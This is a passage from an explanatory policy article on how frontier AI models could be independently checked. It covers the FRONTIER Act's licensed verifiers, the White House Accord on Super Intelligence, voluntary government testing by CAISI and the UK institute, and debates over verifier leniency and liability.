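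The two sponsors' versions differ on state law. The original would stop states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

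Verifiers wouldn't start work soon even if the bill passed. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once it licensed the first verifier with room for a client, the largest companies would have up to a year to hire one. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and Commerce licensed that verifier in December, those companies could wait until December 2028. If no organization qualified for a license, they would never have to hire a verifier.

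### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, and nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

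Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. It also promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text at length.

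The Accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or set a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its commitments also don't cover who pays the auditor or what the auditor can see or publish. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm, showing it a few documents and leaving the report unpublished. Giving METR employee-level access, as Anthropic has done, would also keep the promise.

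The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring notes that this could raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An independent standards body would reduce those concerns and keep companies from setting the standards they have to meet.

By early December the signatories had mainly agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each signatory would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. OpenAI has linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the Accord.

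Public deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice. But the public could learn an auditor's name on 31 December and still know little about whether the auditor can see the evidence.

### What government testers can demand

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models under agreements with the companies that make them. It can't make a company hand over an unreleased model, and it can't stop a release. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary agreements. Each company decides whether to give the institute an early version of a model, how long the institute can test it, and whether to switch off the safeguards.

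Companies have good reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers can bring classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and refusing them would look bad. But a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects to do badly, which is when its consent would be most useful to the public.

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for government review of advanced models. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before public release and get protection for their intellectual property (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). The White House then decided not to publish its evaluation framework (Fortune, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Parts may need to be secret, but if a company announces that its model passed the review, readers won't know what it had to do to pass. The Washington Examiner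 opinion piece *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* complains that a few large companies will know the criteria while smaller competitors have to guess.

A legal duty to submit models for testing wouldn't guarantee an effective check. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal that would make CAISI's tests mandatory before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. If an agency needed eight weeks for a proper test but had only four, the requirement would mostly delay releases.

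### Should licensed private firms do the checking?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue that AI changes too fast for Congress or an agency to write good tests into law. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants competing verifiers that can improve their methods and lose their licenses if their work fails in practice. Private organizations can also pay more than the government and hire specialists quickly. The bill lets a verifier subcontract parts of an assessment, so a general auditor could bring in biologists for questions about weapons.

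This argument is right that expertise is scarce, but the government would still need it under licensing. Before granting a license, Commerce would have to find that every part of the applicant's plan was adequate, and it couldn't do that well without people who understand the tests. The FAA had the legal power to supervise Boeing's delegated staff and still misunderstood MCAS. The UK institute shows that a government can build a strong technical team if it pays for one.

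Critics worry that verifiers will compete for clients by being lenient, but several of the bill's provisions may discourage this. Verifiers must show that they are independent of the AI industry, send their full reports to Commerce, and certify that they haven't left out anything important. They can lose their licenses if models they verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Commerce can also order another assessment to check a finding, like the repeat checks on Gujarat's pollution auditors.

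These protections would help, but the company would still choose its verifier. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill focuses on "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. If six companies share four verifiers, most verifiers will have one or two clients, and losing one could cost them half their income or more. The threat of losing a license is also weaker when disasters are rare, since a lenient verifier could earn fees for a decade before anything exposed it. Having Commerce assign the verifiers and make routine, random repeat checks would deal with much of this, but the bill as introduced provides for neither.

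People who want lighter regulation have a different worry about there being so few verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, argues that a shortage of approved inspectors can work like a ban. The bill addresses this fairly well. Only the largest companies would need a licensed verifier, the requirement would start once one has capacity, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the market was working. Smaller developers would still have to find an ordinary auditor.

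The next objection is that a certificate could protect companies from lawsuits, as California's SB 813 would have done explicitly in its original form. A company protected by a weak certificate has less reason to fix a danger that the verifier missed, though the bill's defenders could argue that companies need a reward for volunteering to be checked.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the licensed verifier that assessed it only for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue a verifier for carelessness. Women with PIP implants had a better chance in France, where a court held TÜV Rheinland liable. Verifiers may need some protection, because one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and few organizations would take the job. A cap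 on damages would address that concern while still giving verifiers a reason to be careful.

The bill doesn't give AI companies the same immunity, and Trahan's office says the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. A company could still show a jury the verifier's favorable reports as evidence that it had been careful. That seems fair if the verifier saw everything, but much less so if the company withheld relevant records.

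Some lawmakers would rather have the government check AI models. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X. A government reviewer wouldn't need to please a client, and the public could hold elected officials responsible for its decisions. But an administration that wants to win an AI race could rush its testers or keep their criteria secret. Alternatively, private verifiers could do routine assessments and a government team could repeat some of them.

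Another option is to rely on liability alone. Companies would decide how to check their models and pay for any harm they caused. This avoids both lenient verifiers and slow agencies. It works well for harms like a robotaxi collision, where the victim is known and the company can afford to pay, but poorly for a catastrophe, where the damage may be more than the company can pay.
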